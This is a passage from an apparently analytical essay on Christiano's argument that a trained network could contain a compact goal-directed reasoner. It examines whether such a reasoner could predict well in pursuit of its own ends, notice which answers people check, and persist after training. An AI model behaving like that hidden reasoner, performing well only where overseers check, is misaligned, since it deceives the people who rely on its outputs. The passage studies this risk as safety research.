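A practical learner can't simulate a universe, so the first two claims fail for it in their original form. Christiano's later version replaces both with a weaker claim, that some functions the learner can represent amount to a compact reasoner with goals. This claim is about a particular network's capacity and doesn't require the breadth of the universal prior or unlimited computation. It becomes easier to accept as networks grow more capable.

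The reasoner's motive also changes, since it need not care about other universes, only about something that good predictions would help it obtain. It also avoids nostalgebraist's dilemma, because the learner it has to understand is an ordinary program. But it would still have to recognise which of its answers people would check.

The fourth claim remains an open question, because no theorem rules it out and no measurement supports it. The relevant quantity is now a share of the parameter space that training can reach, instead of a number of bits. Most of the argument depends on this claim in both versions.

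The last claim, that the reasoner keeps its weight while waiting, becomes weaker during training and stronger after it. In a mixture, a hypothesis that has predicted everything correctly keeps its odds against every equally successful rival. A reasoner inside a network trained by gradient descent has no such protection, because each step may change its goals along with the rest of the network. Once training stops, the network no longer updates, so it could go on making the same error until someone noticed and retrained it, whereas a mixture would reduce the reasoner's weight after enough observed errors.
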